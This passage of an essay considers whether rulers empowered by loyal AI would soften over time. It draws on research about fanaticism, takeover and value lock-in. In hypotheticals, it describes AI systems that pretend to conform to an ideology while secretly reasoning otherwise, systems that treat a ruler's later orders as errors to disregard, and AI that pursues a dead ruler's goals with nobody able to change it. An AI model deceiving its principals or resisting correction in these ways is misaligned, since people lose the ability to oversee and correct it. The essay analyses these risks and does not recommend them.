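A ruler has one strong reason to want honest advice, because false reassurance about a weapon or a rival could destroy him. Tetraspace thinks this applies to building advanced AI, because a leader who fires researchers for reporting that they might not be able to control it may end up with AI that nobody controls. Althaus and colleagues add that fanatics who insist that their AI systems reflect their worldview may lose to rivals whose systems are designed to find the truth.

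A ruler could try to get honest advice about weapons and flattery about doctrine, as Stalin more or less did with physics and biology. AI might make this easier. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a fanatic's AI systems could appear to conform to his ideology while secretly reasoning from evidence to stay competitive. The state would then run well, and the ruler would take its success as proof that he was right.

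### Whether safety would soften a ruler

The essay on Putin argues that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from their position. A dictator who relies on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, even if he would rather not. If AI removed that need, he might stop doing these things.

Safety could also weaken the ideology, because it is harder to believe that the in-group's survival depends on hostility towards outsiders when no outsider can do any harm. Kruglanski's theory also allows for a softening, because a wish for comfort and family can return as commitment to a cause weakens.

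This argument works best for cruelty that serves a purpose. Commenters on the essay objected that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that people who seize total power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and may be vengeful or sadistic. The essayist replies that the struggle for power selects mainly for competence.

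Hatred can also rest on a belief that enemies deserve to suffer, and safety does not change that belief. Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They counted those who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, to punish evil people forever, and who confirmed in separate answers that the worst people should suffer forever and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent gave all these answers, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers caution that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, and agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it.

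The Islamic Group's leaders changed course in prison, and al-Sharaa broke with al-Qaeda in the middle of a war, so neither case tests whether safety makes people more moderate.

Boredom and curiosity may be the most promising pressures, because they can affect a ruler even when no one is left to oppose him. He may have decades to fill. He might read the books he banned, or ask an AI system how the war looked to the other side and be troubled by the answer. This is speculation, and a bored ruler could just as easily turn to new conquests.

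The people around a ruler can sometimes restrain him, but a ruler insulated by AI could also begin as a moderate and become an extremist with nobody to stop him. A commenter on Althaus and colleagues' article argued that anyone's values may drift, so a great imbalance of power is dangerous even when the powerful person is benevolent.

### When a change of mind comes too late

Loyal AI would make a ruler less likely to change his mind. If he did, the result would depend on what his AI systems obey. If they followed his current orders, he could end a persecution in an afternoon, much faster than the Islamic Group's leaders could win over their members.

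The systems might instead follow fixed principles, such as those of a holy book or a party programme. The ruler's opinion would then no longer matter. If he ordered them to release the prisoners, they could treat the order as a mistake, or as a sign that enemies had influenced him.

A ruler who is a convinced believer has reasons to tell his AI systems to disregard any later order that departs from the doctrine. He may worry that someone will drug him, blackmail him or deceive him with false evidence, or that he will become weak in old age. Althaus and colleagues expect fanatics to try to lock in their values like this because they are so sure of being right.

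Some harm also cannot be undone, however the systems work, even if the ruler comes to regret it. AI could let him finish a genocide before he has had time for doubts. Carter took nine years to unlearn his hatred, and if a ruler took that long, the people he hated might all be dead by then.

Until now, death has limited how long a dictator can rule. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors abandoned some of the two dictators' harshest policies. This did not require either dictator to change his mind. Althaus and colleagues think that life extension, or a computer simulation of the ruler's brain, might allow a dictator to rule indefinitely.

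A longer life would also give him more time to change. If he had a constant 1 percent chance each year of giving up his beliefs, he would have about a 26 percent chance of doing so within 30 years and about a 95 percent chance within 300. But the chance may not be constant. If half of such rulers could never change, the figure for 300 years would be about 48 percent. Meanwhile, his subjects would have lived under the old policy for generations.

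Even the ruler's death might not bring change. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders might use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Human heirs have their own ambitions and doubts, and some eventually challenge what they inherited, but AI systems built to carry out a dead ruler's orders might never do so. Nobody would be left with the authority to change those systems.
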